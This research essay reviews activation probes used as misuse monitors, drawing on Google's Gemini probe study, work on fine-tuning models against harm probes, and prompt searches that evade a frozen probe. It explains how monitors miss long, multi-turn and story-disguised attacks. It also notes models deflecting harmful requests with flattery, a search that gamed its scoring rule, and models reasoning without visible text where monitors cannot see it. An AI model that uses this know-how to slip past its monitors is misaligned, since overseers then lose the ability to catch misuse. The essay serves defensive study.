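*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests how a monitor performs when its inputs differ from its training data. The probes, developed at Google DeepMind, flag requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look much like ordinary questions from people who defend computer systems. They read only the user's messages, not the model's replies.

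The team left very long prompts out of the main training data because including them made training 22 times as expensive. The harmless long prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of it computer code. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens can't detect a harmful request surrounded by that much other material. Suppose 50 tokens of a request score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a 60-token prompt, the average is (250 − 10) / 60 = 4. In a 1,000-token prompt, it is (250 − 950) / 1,000 = −0.7, and the probe misses the request.

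Kramár and colleagues tried a design called MultiMax, which uses the highest score instead of the average. It detects a harmful request in a prompt of any length, but a long harmless prompt is much more likely than a short one to contain a misleading token. Their preferred design computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest. They also tried about 2,500 other designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones.

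| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Highest score (MultiMax) | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
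| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The ten-token design mostly solves the problem of length. It still misses a quarter of the attacks that build up over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It misses more than 40 percent of the stories, which were not in the training data. Kirch and colleagues' probes had similar trouble with attack methods that were absent from their training data.

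The paper describes the stories as adaptive red-teaming, but an attacker could adapt much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once, without seeing how the probe responded. The team had first tried revising the attack after each failure and found this no better than a single rewrite. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They report that every classifier missed at least 1 percent of the known jailbreaks, although one variant in their results missed 0.8 percent and flagged 44 percent of the long harmless prompts.

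The team combined the error rates into one score, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic by far the most weight because real attacks are rare. They write that one of their probes beats every language model they tested by this measure, but its error is 2.50 percent, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04. The scores also don't match the stated formula, which counts a missed attack as 5 and a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 50. They match only if a missed attack counts as 2. With the stated weights, the error would be about 4.2 percent for the ten-token probe and 3.1 percent for Flash.

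Combining a probe with Flash did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. The probe decides the cases where its score is very high or very low, and Flash decides the rest. As at Anthropic, an attack with a low enough score gets no further check. Google has put misuse probes into the Gemini models that people use.

### Training a model against a probe

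A fixed set of test prompts doesn't adapt to the probe, but a model rewarded during training for a better probe score may change in ways that improve the score without changing its behavior.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) describes experiments that fine-tuned chat models with no working refusal mechanism to lower a harm probe's score on their own writing. A penalty kept the models from drifting too far from the originals. When the probe stayed frozen, the models remained useful but still wrote mostly harmful answers. Fine-tuning had moved their activations across the probe's boundary without removing the information about harm.

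For example, suppose harmless text scores between −7 and −5 and harmful text between 2 and 4, with the boundary at zero. If fine-tuning lowers every harmful score by 5, harmful text will score between −3 and −1. The frozen probe then classifies all of it as harmless, but a new boundary at −4 would still perfectly separate harmful from harmless text.

Retraining the probe, either continually or from scratch at every step, gave much better results. Shifting the activations then does little to evade the probe, because its boundary moves with them. Harmful answers fell substantially, with a modest loss of usefulness. The models rarely refused outright, and tended instead to treat a harmful request as innocent or to change the subject in a flattering way. A newly trained probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer, so later monitors could still use that difference.

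Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found less damage to a frozen probe. They worked with Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, and measured how often it replied toxically to toxic online comments. In their first method, they had the model write five replies to each comment, then trained it to prefer the reply the probe rated least toxic over the one the probe rated most toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23 to 14 percent, and the probe's AUC was still 0.98 afterward.

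Their second method trained the model to imitate toxic comments while directly penalizing it for activations that the probe rated as toxic. The imitation training raised toxic replies from 22 to 38 percent without the penalty and to 35 percent with it. The probe used in the penalty became slightly less accurate, but training a new one restored the accuracy.

Choosing between finished replies may be safer than a direct penalty because training can then adjust the activations only through the text. Wehner and Fritz suggest a similar explanation. But they ran each experiment only once, and with 100 test prompts, the difference between 35 and 38 percent is three replies. The AUC of 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it looks, since Cao and colleagues' results show that an AUC that high is compatible with missing more than a third of harmful requests.

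### Searching against a probe

An attacker's search can exploit a frozen probe in the same way, but by changing the prompt instead of the model. Rewording the prompt can move the activations along the probe's direction, lowering the predicted chance of refusal without making the model more likely to answer. The search then keeps a prompt that the model still refuses.

AutoDAN chooses among finished texts, like Wehner and Fritz's first method. But it may choose from 128 candidates in each of up to 50 rounds, which puts far more selection pressure on the probe than picking from five replies. This could be one reason the layer-1 probe guided the search so badly on the 27B model.

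Kramár and colleagues ran into a cruder version of the problem when they used AlphaEvolve to improve their test attacks. Some of the attacks became so long that they crashed the servers. The scoring rule counted a missing response as a success, so the team changed it. A search that exploits a probe is harder to notice, because its candidates can look normal.

The fine-tuning results suggest retraining the probe during the search. Some of the necessary labels would take no extra compute, because the model already answers the top-ranked candidates and a judge reads the answers. Those are also the candidates where the probe's mistakes do the most harm. Labeling others would take more compute. In the worked example for a 7B model, the probe saves 134 TFLOPs per step, and one response and verdict take about 36, so four extra labels per step would use up the saving.

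A prompt attacking a monitored model has to get the model to answer while keeping the harm probe's score low. These aims can conflict, because a disguise that hides the request from the probe may also confuse the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two of the disguises that attackers had used on the earlier system. Its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. They warn that the loss varies, so attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

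Attackers with full access to a model and its activation monitor can often evade the monitor. Attackers without that access have a harder job because a blocked request gives them little feedback. This protection depends on the company keeping the monitor's scores private and limiting repeated attempts.

The type of probe may also matter. Wehner and Fritz cite a 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner, who used reinforcement learning to train models against several types. The models learned to evade standard linear probes, but probes that used attention or the highest token score held up better. In Google's tests, both of those types also handled unfamiliar inputs better than probes that used a plain average.

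### Finding failures before attackers do

Developers can use a probe-guided search on their own models for adversarial training, in which they find inputs that cause failures and add them to the training data. A faster search could supply more of these examples. Collu and colleagues suggest this defensive use of their method, though the 13 percent saving in total time on the 27B model wouldn't increase the supply by much.

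The search can fail by producing a prompt that the probe rates as likely to work but that the model refuses. An attacker has no use for this prompt, but a developer can label it correctly and use it to retrain the probe.

Companies have begun to automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met that goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. An internal system can have an advantage over bounty participants because the company can give it the classifier's scores.

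Cunningham and colleagues still recommend regular testing by people, since a defense tuned to automated tests can end up working only on those tests. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, which a better probe wouldn't prevent.

### Monitoring the model itself

A company can also use activations to monitor the model for misconduct. The monitors could follow a chain of thought as the model writes it or check whether the model internally treats text from a web page as the user's, but some of the relevant reasoning may never appear as text. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6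 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes tools for reading activations more urgent.

Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The weapons probe's task is easier because its developers know what they are looking for, can produce labeled examples and can pay people to attack the probe. A monitor for misconduct also has to catch behavior that nobody has thought to label.
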